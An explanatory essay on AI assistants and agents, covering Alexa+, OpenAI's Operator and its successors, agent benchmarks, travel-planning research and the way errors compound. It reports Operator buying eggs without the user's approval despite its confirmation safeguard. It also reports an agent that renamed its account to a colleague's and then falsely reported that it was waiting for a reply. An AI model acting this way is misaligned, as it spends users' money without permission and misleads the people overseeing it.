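Amazon launched Alexa in 2014 with the same intent-and-slot design, and outside developers added thousands of "skills", each with its own list of phrases. In September 2023 Amazon demonstrated a version of Alexa based on a language model. It announced the product, Alexa+, in February 2025 and began releasing it at the end of March, about 18 months after the demonstration, a somewhat shorter gap than Apple's.

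The change was especially hard for Alexa because people use it to control lights, locks, heating and music at home. They expect a light to respond to Alexa about as quickly as it would to a wall switch, which they can use instead.

To turn off a lamp with the old Alexa, users had to say a name from its list, such as "living room lamp two", and many households learned to recite these names. A language model can work out which lamp a user means by "turn off the lamp by the sofa". But the lamp responds only to an exact command, such as `set_power(device="lamp-07", state="off")`, and the model produces this command piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities. A slightly different word usually does no harm in a chat answer, whereas `lamp-7` in this command may match no device. The software around the model can prevent that by accepting only names from the household's list, though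 the model can still pick the wrong lamp. The old Alexa made mistakes too, but the same words usually produced the same mistake, so users could learn to avoid it.

Small error rates matter because people give so many of these commands. A household that gives Alexa 30 commands a day would see about two failures a week at a 99% success rate. At 80%, which Apple reported for its best case, it would see six a day.

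Large models can also be slow, because they have to process the request, the list of devices and their instructions before they start producing a command. Daniel Rausch, who oversees Alexa at Amazon, told *The New York Times* in 2025 that Alexa+ took more than 30 seconds to play a song in an early internal demonstration. To reduce the delay, Amazon combined more than 70 models and sends each request to a suitable one, so that simple commands don't have to wait for the largest. This routing introduces errors of its own, because the program that chooses the model has to estimate quickly how much processing a request needs, and even a short one like "Turn it down a bit" could refer to the music, the heating or the lights.

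It is hard to say how many people use Alexa+. When Amazon announced it, the company counted more than 600 million Alexa devices, but that figure covers the old system and includes many households with several speakers. About a million people had access in June 2025. The browser version reached the UK in July 2026 (Wilmot, 2026, *Alexa.com is officially live in the UK*), and by October Alexa+ was free for all Amazon Prime members on Echo devices, tablets, the app and the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Tens of millions of people can therefore use it at no extra cost, though many of them probably still ask mainly for timers and music.

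Some complaints about Alexa have little to do with the new software. *4 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Alexa Devices* (Schmid, 2026) lists privacy and intrusive advertisements alongside performance quirks. Other complaints are recent, and *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered* (Trock, 2026) links some odd interactions to software changes. In the autumn, Alexa+ repeated the syllable "la" to some users for minutes on end. One of them had been discussing a Star Trek-themed area in the virtual world Second Life. Amazon confirmed the fault, said it affected a small number of users, and began releasing a fix, according to PCWPlus' *Percekig csak lalalázott az Alexa, az Amazon már javítja a hibát*. The fault did no harm, but engineers testing the old Alexa would not have had to check for it, because that version took its replies from templates.

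## OpenAI's Operator and the forecasts for 2025

Siri AI can act in an app only if a developer has declared the action. OpenAI's Operator, which came out more than a year earlier, avoided that restriction by using websites as people do, with a screen, a mouse pointer and a keyboard. OpenAI released it on January 23, 2025, to US subscribers to its Pro plan, which then cost $200 a month. Willison (2025) noted in *Introducing Operator* that it closely resembled a demonstration Anthropic had released the previous October.

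OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, a month of confident forecasts about AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", and thought they might "materially change the output of companies". He had also called 2025 the year that "agents will work" (ITPro, *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*, 2025). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the *Financial Times* that 2025 would be the year AI could do what "a PhD student or an early degree professional in a field" can do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, had predicted on January 1 that agents would be hyped constantly but would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". All but the ITPro quotation appear in Marcus (2025), *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*.

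Nobody attached a task or a success rate to these forecasts, so scoring them takes some interpretation.

### How Operator used a website

In one of its trials, OpenAI asked Operator to find a London concert hall on the booking site Tagvenue. The hall had to seat 150 people, be available on February 22 from 9 am, cost under £90 an hour, and have parking and wheelchair access.

According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), Operator worked in the kind of screenshot loop that an assistant would need for the dentist's website. Before each action, the model reasoned in writing about the latest screenshot and the earlier ones. Because it worked from pixels, it had to give a position for each click, such as `click(x=640, y=312)` for the search box. The next screenshot should then have shown a cursor in the box, and the model could type "London", pick a suggestion, and go on to the date, the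 number of guests and the price.

Each step depends on reading a screenshot correctly. If a calendar shows two months side by side, February 22 and March 22 are close together, and clicking the wrong one produces no error message. A grayed-out button can look much like an active one. Models have become much better at this. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating controls in screenshots, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% for the model of that name, released in September 2026, and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July.

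The page can also change after the harness takes the screenshot. A newsletter pop-up may open, or a late-loading advertisement may push the list of halls down, so the click lands on the wrong one. The model can usually catch the mistake in the next screenshot if it checks for it.

OpenAI trained Operator to hand control of the browser to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, and the user had to watch it work on email and financial sites. These precautions were sensible for a new product, but they meant the user could not always leave to do something else.

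Operator was slow, too, and so was its successor, ChatGPT agent. An OpenAI research lead told *Wired* in July 2025 that ordering cupcakes with ChatGPT agent had taken about an hour, because the order was very specific. In September 2026 Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI executive's claim that GPT-6 Astra fills out forms and navigates web pages "often at superhuman speed". That may be true of a single form, but OpenAI estimates that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on the long tasks in the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

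Clicking is probably no longer the main difficulty for computer-use agents. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% were marked wrongly, usually because the scoring program had rejected a valid result. Among the genuine failures, bad plans and missing checks outnumbered errors in finding or operating controls. However, *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals to find where agents go wrong, still lists misplaced clicks among the critical faults, along with actions unrelated to the subgoal.

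### Ten tries at each request

OpenAI published unusually frank results for Operator on live websites. It gave the agent eight requests and ran each one ten times.

| Request | Successes in ten tries |
|---|---|
| Create a Todoist project with seven groceries | 10 |
| Make a Spotify playlist of popular 1990s songs | 10 |
| Find a map of bear habitats on Britannica and compare three species | 10 |
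| Find a deal on a particular soda at Target | 9 |
| Find the concert hall, with hints about the hours and the site's filters | 8 |
| Enter and format a text in an unfamiliar HTML editor | 4 |
| Find the concert hall, without the hints | 3 |
| Find an energy-efficient Seattle townhouse on Redfin within set limits of price and size | 3 |

Operator did well when it had to repeat a simple action, such as adding groceries to a list, and badly when it had to satisfy many conditions at once. In two of the tests the user wanted the same concert hall, but one request gave the full hours and told Operator to look in the filters section. Operator succeeded in 8 of ten tries with these hints and 3 of ten without them. A gap at least this wide would appear by chance about 7% of the time even if the wording made no difference, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the effect is real, it limits Operator's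 usefulness as an assistant, because someone who knows a site well enough to give such hints has less need of an agent.

OpenAI's staff were open about the preview's limits. Yash Kumar, who worked on Operator, told AARP that "it also fails miserably at a lot of things". OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) warned that Operator had trouble with slideshows and with managing calendars, a serious gap in a personal assistant. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) pointed out that people could already easily do everything Operator completed in the launch demonstrations without an agent.

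### Benchmark scores since launch

At launch, Operator's model scored below people on two benchmarks. OSWorld sets tasks on a full desktop computer, involving files, spreadsheets and settings. The model completed 38.1% of them, far above the previous best of 22.0%, while people completed 72.4%. WebArena uses imitation shops, forums and other websites that researchers host themselves. The model scored 58.1% on it, compared with 57.1% for an earlier web agent and 78.2% for people.

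Researchers rebuilt OSWorld in July 2025 as OSWorld-Verified, which has 369 tasks. They fixed more than 300 bugs, according to gentic.news. Operator's model scored about 31% on the new version. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists 72.6% as the best score at the end of 2025. That system made ten attempts at each task and selected one. A version limited to a single attempt, which is all a user normally gets, scored 66.0%. By August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0%, and an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed, which could write code as well as click, had scored 90.2%. Agents have therefore passed the human baseline, although that baseline comes from the original test, not the corrected one. OpenAI has published no comparable update for WebArena and did not list a WebArena score for GPT-6 Astra.

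OSWorld 2.0, the harder successor to OSWorld, has longer tasks and gives partial credit for reaching checkpoints. Its tasks include submitting an expense claim and filling out an application related to a student visa. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% in September. The two figures are not directly comparable because, according to OpenAI, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with modified tasks and grading, and because OpenAI tested Astra only on the tasks that work without internet access.

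Partial credit makes these scores overstate how useful the models are, since a user can't submit a visa application with only three of its four pages filled in. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* gives the best rate of full completion as about 20.6%, for Claude Opus 4.8, whose partial score was 54.8%. Newer models have much higher partial scores and presumably finish more tasks.

At least some of this progress must carry over to errands on live websites, since finding a button takes the same skill on a copy of a shop's site as on the real one. Operator's model could already do most simple tasks on live sites at launch. It scored 87% on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses sites such as Amazon and Google Maps, and OpenAI attributed the score to the tasks being relatively simple.

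The benchmarks leave out much of the difficulty of real errands. Self-hosted shops don't need to block agents or check whether the customer is human. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent chooses a suite at the Paris hotel Le Meurice but has to stop before the page for the guest's personal information, which is about where the risk begins. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) argued that most earlier benchmarks used static pages with clean text, and that it was still easier to do the work oneself. Steelman Labs, a startup that wants a different approach to computer use, wrote this before GPT-6 Astra came out, but its point about static pages applies whichever model is tested.

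### The egg purchase

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked Operator to compare egg prices. It bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery. Fowler had not authorized any purchase, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

Fowler had given Operator the logins for some grocery delivery services, without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts. Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator instead switched to Instacart and kept clicking while Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, the credit card app sent an alert about an Instacart purchase, Fowler recounts in the column excerpted by the AI Incident Database.

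One of OpenAI's safeguards, requiring Operator to ask for approval before submitting any order, should clearly have prevented this. A second safeguard, handing the browser over to the user when a site needs payment details, was probably never triggered because Instacart already had the card. The permission to add eggs may have contributed to the mistake, but it was for a price check at a different shop.

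OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. According to Fowler's column, reprinted by the NZ Herald, the company was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations. The word "occasionally" suggests this was not the only case. OpenAI had trained the model to ask before ordering, but training does not guarantee that it will ask every time. A checkout locked until the user confirms would stop it from ordering without permission.

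With ChatGPT Wallet, introduced in November 2026, the user reviews the merchant, items and total, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan before a dot pays. The dot never receives the real card number, according to OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу* (2026), the Ukrainian edition of its release notes. The approval step would stop an unapproved purchase made through Wallet, but it would not by itself have protected Fowler, whose card was on file with the shop. Dots can now log in to websites with saved passwords, so for cards stored there, the user still relies on the dot to ask first or on OpenAI's separate check to catch an unapproved purchase.

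OpenAI's tests suggest that harmful actions have become rarer. On an internal set of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior, GPT-5.6 Sol had a failure rate of 22.0% and GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 2.4%. With an automatic reviewer, the rates fell to 4.3% and 1.8%. Because OpenAI picked the tasks for their difficulty, the rate on ordinary errands should be lower, but nobody has published that rate.

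### From Operator to dots

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent and announced that the separate site would close. Operator had worked by reading screenshots and clicking. The new agent could also read a calendar through a direct connection and use a text browser for long pages, keeping the visual browser for sites that required it.

The reception was poor. Marcus quoted a normally enthusiastic AI commentator who could not find a use for ChatGPT agent that matched its limited capabilities. Another user asked it for a work report and received a mangled document with outdated information and gibberish footnotes. Marcus was collecting complaints, so these are not a fair sample, but they came from people who wanted the product to work.

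A year later, OpenAI added ChatGPT Work, an agent that gathers material from apps and files to produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Android Authority covered the launch on July 9 in *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* (2026). Agents called dots followed in September. A dot has a browser, like Operator, but can also connect to more than 4,000 apps, so clicking through a website is now one method among several (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*).

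Dots also find some of their own work. Siegler thinks this helps with a problem that held back earlier assistants: people faced a blank page and an agent that could supposedly do anything. Ortiz, a skeptic who had rarely found a helpful use for an agent, set up a dot and gave it no further input. Ortiz then began to get notifications about things it had noticed, and was "honestly amazed". This contrasts sharply with the experience of the commentator who couldn't think of a use for ChatGPT agent, but one reporter's good experience doesn't show how often dots complete an errand correctly.

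It is hard to tell how many people use any of these products. Neither OpenAI's announcement of Operator nor Ortiz's report on the December expansion of dots gives user numbers. Altman told Ortiz that the company had started with Pro subscribers partly to learn how people would use dots. OpenAI is letting business customers try dots at no extra cost until January 13, 2027, which will make any early usage figures hard to interpret.

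### How the forecasts turned out

Marcus was right about 2025, at least for personal errands. In March of that year, the research firm CB Insights surveyed more than 40 customers of AI agents, and nearly half cited reliability as a problem (Lazzaro, 2025, *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn’t match the hype*). With five months of the year left, Marcus knew of no agent that was reliable outside very narrow uses. Marcus was judging his own prediction, and "very narrow" is vague, but the year-end scores support the verdict. An agent that fails a third of its desktop tasks on a single attempt is too unreliable to make purchases unsupervised.

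Marcus's explanation has held up less well. In his 2025 post, he blamed the failures on language models themselves, which he described as mimics without understanding, and doubted that they could ever be the basis for dependable agents. Since then, systems built on language models have improved from about 31% to 86% on OSWorld-Verified. As of December 2026, no one has published a failure rate for the new assistants, so the forecast's claim about reliability remains unresolved for errands on live websites.

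Altman's workforce forecast could hardly fail, because he hedged it with "may" and "first". A few agents at a few companies would be enough, and the customers in the CB Insights survey were already using some by March. It is much more doubtful that agents had materially changed what companies produced by the end of 2025. They did change programming. By July 2026 even Steelman Labs, in a post about the failures of agents, wrote that they were transforming software development. "Agents will work" was a bolder claim, and it was wrong for anyone who wanted to hand over errands in 2025.

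The accuracy of Amodei's forecast depends on which part of a PhD student's work is considered. For the job as a whole, it was premature in 2025. Marcus cited a Carnegie Mellon benchmark, AgentCompany, on which agents failed 70% of the time on some tasks. In mathematics, AI has since gone well past the forecast. GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Most doctoral students never improve a result of that standing. But AI is still much less reliable on long computer tasks such as visa paperwork, which students can be expected to complete for themselves. The best published completion rate on tasks of that kind was about one in five in July 2026.

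## Planning a trip: the TravelPlanner experiments

Operator did worst on requests that combined many conditions, and a trip combines more of them than most errands. Siegler points out that people always cite travel as the example for personal assistants, and calls the booking part "a minefield of options and edge cases". The choices depend on one another, since the flight sets the day a traveler reaches a city, and the day determines which restaurants are open and which hotels have rooms. The agent has to look most of this up, because a language model's memory of prices and opening hours may be years old. A mostly correct plan can still be worthless, for example if it makes the traveler miss the only train to the second city.

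### Why the cheapest flight can be the wrong one

Suppose a user with celiac disease wants to see Porto, Lisbon and Seville, with two nights in each, arriving on Sunday and flying home on Saturday. The budget is $1,450. The user doesn't want to double back, so the trip has to start in Porto or Seville, with Lisbon in the middle. Flights into Porto and home from Seville cost $480, and the reverse costs $540. Lisbon has a highly rated hotel at $260 for two nights and a plain one at $180. Everything else comes to $690. (The prices and opening hours are invented.)

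An agent that takes the best option at each step will choose the $480 flights and the better hotel. The plan totals $1,430 and looks complete, but it puts the user in Porto on Sunday and Monday, when the only kitchen there that is safe for someone with celiac disease is closed. Changing the hotel or train can't solve this, because the flights determine which days the user is in Porto.

| Trip starts in | Lisbon hotel | Total | Result |
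|---|---|---|---|
| Porto | Highly rated | $1,430 | No safe dinner in Porto |
| Porto | Plain | $1,350 | No safe dinner in Porto |
| Seville | Highly rated | $1,490 | $40 over budget |
| Seville | Plain | $1,410 | Works |

Reversing the route solves the dinner problem but puts the trip over budget, so the agent also has to give up the better hotel in Lisbon, even though nothing was wrong with it. The only plan that works has neither the cheapest flights nor the best hotel. The four combinations in this example are easy to check by hand, but ten pairs of flights and ten hotels in each city would make 10,000.

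### The first results

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned problems like this into a benchmark of 1,225 trip requests, ranging from three days in one city to seven days in three cities. The agent has 30 steps and six tools for searching a fixed database of about four million records, most of them flights. Twenty graduate students wrote a plan for every request, so each has at least one solution. To keep the budgets tight, the researchers based them on the cost of those plans.

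TravelPlanner has three kinds of constraint. Hard constraints are needs the user states, such as a budget, a cuisine or a room that allows pets. Commonsense constraints are unstated. For example, the plan must not invent places, leave out a night's accommodation or repeat a restaurant. Environment constraints are obstacles the agent discovers while searching, such as two cities with no flight between them. A program scores the plan on five hard and eight commonsense constraints, and the plan passes only if it satisfies every one that applies.

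GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the best models available, produced a passing plan for about six of the 1,000 test requests (0.6%). The other four models produced none. Finding the facts was only part of the difficulty, because GPT-4-Turbo still passed on only 4.4% of requests when the researchers gave it the relevant information. In that easier version, it satisfied 80.6% of the commonsense constraints, but only 15.2% of its plans satisfied all of them. A simple program that always took the cheapest option produced no passing plans.

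In one failed run, the agent kept searching for flights on the wrong dates even though the searches returned no results. In another, it gave the outbound and return flights the same flight number. In a third, the agent wrote that it should keep costs down but then picked options more or less at random.

Some of the rules, such as the one against eating at the same restaurant twice, are stricter than many travelers would be, and Xie and colleagues acknowledged that people define common sense differently. But strict rules can't explain much of the result, since GPT-4-Turbo kept to the budget in only 25% to 37% of its plans, depending on the difficulty of the request, even when it was given the facts it needed.

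### Kambhampati's case for an outside checker

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, offered an explanation for such failures. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, he, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models retrieve something resembling a plan instead of working one out. The web is full of itineraries, so a model can easily write one that reads well. Making the itinerary executable also requires checking that its parts are compatible, for example that the chosen flights don't rule out the planned dinner.

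Their most striking evidence came from Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order. Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 puzzles, but when the researchers replaced the names of the objects and actions with misleading ones, it solved none. The change would not have affected a conventional planning program, because the underlying puzzle was the same, but the model depended heavily on familiar words.

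Kambhampati's group also doubted that models could catch their own mistakes. They tested GPT-4 on graph coloring, in which the solver must color the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. GPT-4 was no better at checking colorings than at finding them. Asking it to criticize its own answers made its results worse, because it rejected correct colorings and then submitted wrong ones.

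The proposed remedy, LLM-Modulo, pairs the model with outside programs called critics. For the Porto trip, the model would propose a plan, one critic would add up the costs, and another would compare the dinner dates with the opening hours. A controller collects the critics' feedback and sends it back to the model, which tries again until a plan passes every check or the rounds run out. A critic can reject a plan without giving reasons, list its faults or suggest a repair. A plan that breaks a rule can't pass if the critics check that rule correctly, but the model may never propose a good plan.

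The critics helped a lot where the model's guesses were reasonable. In ordinary Blocksworld they raised the success rate to 82% within 15 rounds, but in a disguised version only to about 10%. On TravelPlanner they raised it sixfold with at most ten rounds, but from GPT-3.5-Turbo's baseline of 0.7%, that would still be only about 4%.

Later systems combined the same idea with better models. *TriFlow* (2025), which used GPT-4o and up to eight rounds of refinement, produced passing plans for 91.1% of TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests, though only 80% of the hard ones. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), GPT-4o produced passing plans for 20% of requests on its own, and for 45% after the researchers added a program to refine its plans. The two papers may not have used exactly the same requests, but the software around the model clearly accounts for much of the difference.

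When the agent checks constraints also matters. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) turns each constraint into a condition that the agent must satisfy before the plan can advance. An agent built this way could catch the closed kitchen in Porto before choosing hotels around the wrong flights. Requests with many constraints are still difficult. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), which divides the planning among several agents, succeeded on 36.8% of requests with five or more constraints, compared with 2.1% for a standard agent loop.

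In another design, the model only translates the request into formal constraints, such as `flights + lisbon_hotel + 690 <= 1450`. A solver, a program that searches the possibilities systematically, then finds a combination that satisfies every constraint or proves that none exists. It would find the $1,410 plan for the Porto trip, and with a budget of $1,400 it would report that the trip was impossible. FormalVerify, which is based on formal verification, scored about as well on TravelPlanner as *TriFlow*. Kambhampati and colleagues think that using a model only as a translator wastes its broad knowledge and restricts users to requests the solver's language can express, but they concede that a solver can use far less computation where it works.

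A solver's plan also depends on how accurately the model translates the user's request. If the model leaves out the user's celiac disease, the solver may return the $1,350 plan without flagging a problem. Such omissions are unusually easy to avoid in TravelPlanner because developers know its thirteen rules in advance and can write a check for each. A score of 91% therefore shows that agents can plan well once someone has written down what counts as a good plan, which real users rarely do.

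### What reasoning models changed

A reasoning model writes out intermediate work before it answers, so it can try a combination, find what is wrong with it and try another. Kambhampati and colleagues found in 2024 that prompting models to write out their steps did little to improve their planning, but models trained to reason have done much better.

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a harder benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, requires schedules accurate to the minute, with itemized costs. The data contain hidden obstacles, such as an attraction that closes on the planned day or a flight with two seats left for a party of four. The agents can search but have no outside checker. GPT-5.2 got 0.4% of the travel plans entirely right with reasoning turned off and 35.0% with it set to high.

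By March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 61.5%, according to Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard. But its average scores for common sense and for meeting the user's requirements were slightly lower than GPT-5.2's, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer plans, which is better for travelers. Reasoning does not help every model, and Qwen 3.5 Plus did marginally better at travel planning without it.

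These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot plan at all. An agent that gets six in ten of these schedules completely right, with no program correcting it, is planning in any sense that matters to a user. The evidence better supports the claim that models need an outside check. Nearly four in ten of the best agent's plans still had a fault, and agents often fail to fix problems they have found. In one case from *TravelEval* (2026), an agent reviewing its own plan identified a timing error but left it in the final version, where both days ended between 1:00 and 1:30 in the morning.

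This also happens outside travel. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Claude annotated the runs, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of more than 1,500 papers, likewise conclude that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside grounding.

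The two approaches are also merging. *DeepTravel* uses checkers to train the model. One checker rejects itineraries that are impossible in time or space, another compares the details with the search results, and the model earns a reward for plans that pass. The ride-hailing company DiDi has put the resulting agent into its business travel app. This kind of training may teach a model to avoid many of the faults a critic would catch, but it can't supply current information, such as whether a hotel has sold out since this morning.

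### Wrong facts, wrong combinations and unstated needs

A bad itinerary may contain false facts, combine true facts badly, or ignore something the traveler never spelled out. These failures need different remedies, and agents have become better at avoiding some of them than others. In July 2026, *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues) measured them separately, using 533 solvable trips and 267 impossible ones in a synthetic database. The best of the 15 agents used GPT-5.6 and produced a completely correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable trips, while the median agent did so for 6.6%. The test did not include Anthropic's models, which were unavailable at the researchers' location, and it predates GPT-6 Astra.

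False facts have become fairly rare in these tests. GPT-5.6 invented nothing in 94.9% of its plans. In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo kept to real records in only about a third of its plans when it had to do its own searching. A program can prevent such errors by matching every flight and hotel to a record. It should also compare the details, because Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found agents that looked up a price of ¥100 and wrote ¥150 in the plan. Live booking sites are harder than a frozen database because a price can change between the agent's search and checkout.

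Bad combinations of true facts, as in the $1,430 Porto plan, are harder to eliminate. When the DeepPlanning team examined 80 failed travel runs by Claude Opus 4.5, these were the most common faults, including overlapping activities and days that didn't connect. *PlanningBench* (2026) shows that an average can be misleading here, since GPT-5.4 satisfied 92% of the individual requirements but satisfied all of them in only 63% of tasks. Critics and solvers work well against these faults if they have the right rules.

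GPT-5.6's biggest problem in TREK was unstated needs, which it failed to meet in 53.7% of the tasks that had any. Its next-highest failure rate was 13.3%. A request might mention elderly travelers or a disabled traveler without naming the facilities they would need. The agent could find hotels and attractions with suitable facilities in the database, but often didn't choose them.

This score depends on the researchers' list of what each type of traveler requires. Some elderly travelers would find the list patronizing, and a plan that fails the test might suit them well, but the agents in TREK had no way to ask travelers what they needed.

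### Questions the agent doesn't ask

Many tests of travel planning have no step where the agent can ask the user questions. TravelPlanner gives the agent one request and scores the resulting plan, so an agent that stopped to ask about food would get no credit. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), the planner has a tool that checks its itinerary against the rules, but its instructions forbid it to ask the user anything. Developers who tune their agents on such tests may well be teaching them to guess what users want instead of asking.

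Newer benchmarks do test conversation. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) uses real travel requests to test whether an agent can draw out a user's preferences over several turns and recognize a request it can't fulfill. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 153 written conversations in which the agent must decide at each turn whether to plan, ask a question or report that no solution exists. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made the best plans of the 18 models, chose the wrong kind of response to about 23% of the ambiguous requests in one group of conversations. Even after the user cleared up the ambiguity, the revised plans met only 72% of what the user asked for. This fell to 41% in the longest conversations, when an ambiguous request was added to earlier constraints.

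Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, chose the right kind of response most often, on 90% of turns. Most turns call for a plan, so a model that nearly always plans will score well, and the 90% doesn't show that Gemma is the best at asking questions.

A stored profile could spare the user some questions, but only if the agent applies it. The agents in Trip+ could see each traveler's preferences, including the pace they liked, and still produced exhausting schedules. Chen and colleagues found pacing faults in 99% of Gemini's otherwise valid plans. Their standard may be too strict, since almost every plan failed it, and language models rather than travelers judged how tiring the trips would be. Still, the agents had probably learned from many human itineraries, which also often pack too much into a day.

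Users tire of questions just as they tire of approval requests, so an assistant should ask only those whose answers would change the plan. Some of these have to come early. If the user planning the Porto trip hadn't mentioned celiac disease, the agent would need to ask about food before choosing the flights, because the answer reverses the route. Other questions arise only after a checker finds a conflict. If the better hotel in Lisbon would put the Seville route $40 over budget, the agent can ask whether the user would rather pay the extra $40 or take the plain hotel.

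## How errors accumulate over a long task

A program can check a travel plan before anyone spends money on it. Carrying out the plan takes many more steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and an errand needs n steps in a row, the chance of completing the errand is p^n. For 50 steps at 99% each, that is 0.99^50 = 0.605, so the agent would fail about two in five such errands.

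To complete 99% of 50-step errands, the agent needs a per-step success rate equal to the fiftieth root of 0.99, or about 0.9998. That allows one mistake in roughly 5,000 steps.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.98% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 96.1% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time looks almost the same over a few steps as one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, but over 200 steps the first would succeed 13% of the time and the second 82%. A small improvement in a model can therefore turn a useless assistant into a usable one, which may partly explain why several products appeared so close together in 2026.

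The formula assumes that all steps are independent and equally difficult, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Real errands violate all three assumptions, with different effects.

In the dentist errand, reading the calendar is easy and operating the practice's website is hard. Late steps may also be harder than early ones, for example if the harness has dropped an instruction to make room in the context window. Suppose that 49 steps never fail and one fails half the time. The average success rate is still 99% per step, but the errand succeeds only 50% of the time, rather than the 60.5% expected if every step had a 99% success rate. The errand would also be easier to improve, because engineers would have only one step to fix.

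If any mistake makes an errand fail, the chance of success is the product of each step's chance of going right when every earlier step has gone right. This holds even if one mistake makes another more likely, because the errand has already failed by then. But if the agent can recover, that dependence matters a lot, since an agent that has gone wrong may need several good steps to get back on course.

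### After the first mistake

To measure how often agents recover, researchers have to read their runs step by step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models. In 1,851 of the runs the agent worked by typing commands in a computer terminal, in 565 it fixed problems in software, and in 102 it analyzed biological data. None of the tasks was a household errand, but the coding and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps, roughly what the dentist errand might take.

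The study counted a step as a mistake only if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Reading a file didn't count as a commitment. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Language models then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the coding and terminal runs into 78 types. Invalid commands and repeated actions were common, but they usually followed from an earlier fault. The first mistake was most often in reasoning or planning.

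After their first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. Agents usually noticed a mistake because an error message had appeared. When there was no visible failure, they caught the mistake only about one time in seven.

In the 50-step example, the agent makes no mistake in 60.5% of runs and recovers in 30.5% of the rest, so its overall success rate is 0.605 + 0.395 × 0.305, or about 0.73. Recovery is useful, but it barely lowers the reliability required at each step. An agent that recovers this often still needs a success rate of about 0.9997 per step to complete 99% of its errands.

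Recovery is difficult partly because mistakes cluster. In coding runs, 40.4% of the steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of those that followed a correct one. In terminal runs, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. In both settings, an error was more than ten times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one.

Clustering also leaves more runs free of mistakes than the average error rate would suggest. At the coding rates, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If those mistakes occurred independently, only 25% of 28-step runs would contain none. With clustering, 43% (0.97^28) would contain none, because the agent has a 3% chance of starting a cluster at each step. The remaining runs contain more mistakes each, so they are harder to recover.

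Wang and colleagues, whose study of 95 failed runs showed agents ignoring evidence of their errors, describe a case that resembles an errand. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The agent had failed long before the run ended, and the extra steps only repeated that failure, whereas p^n treats each step as a new chance to fail.

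In Wang and colleagues' sample, the typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have fixed only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

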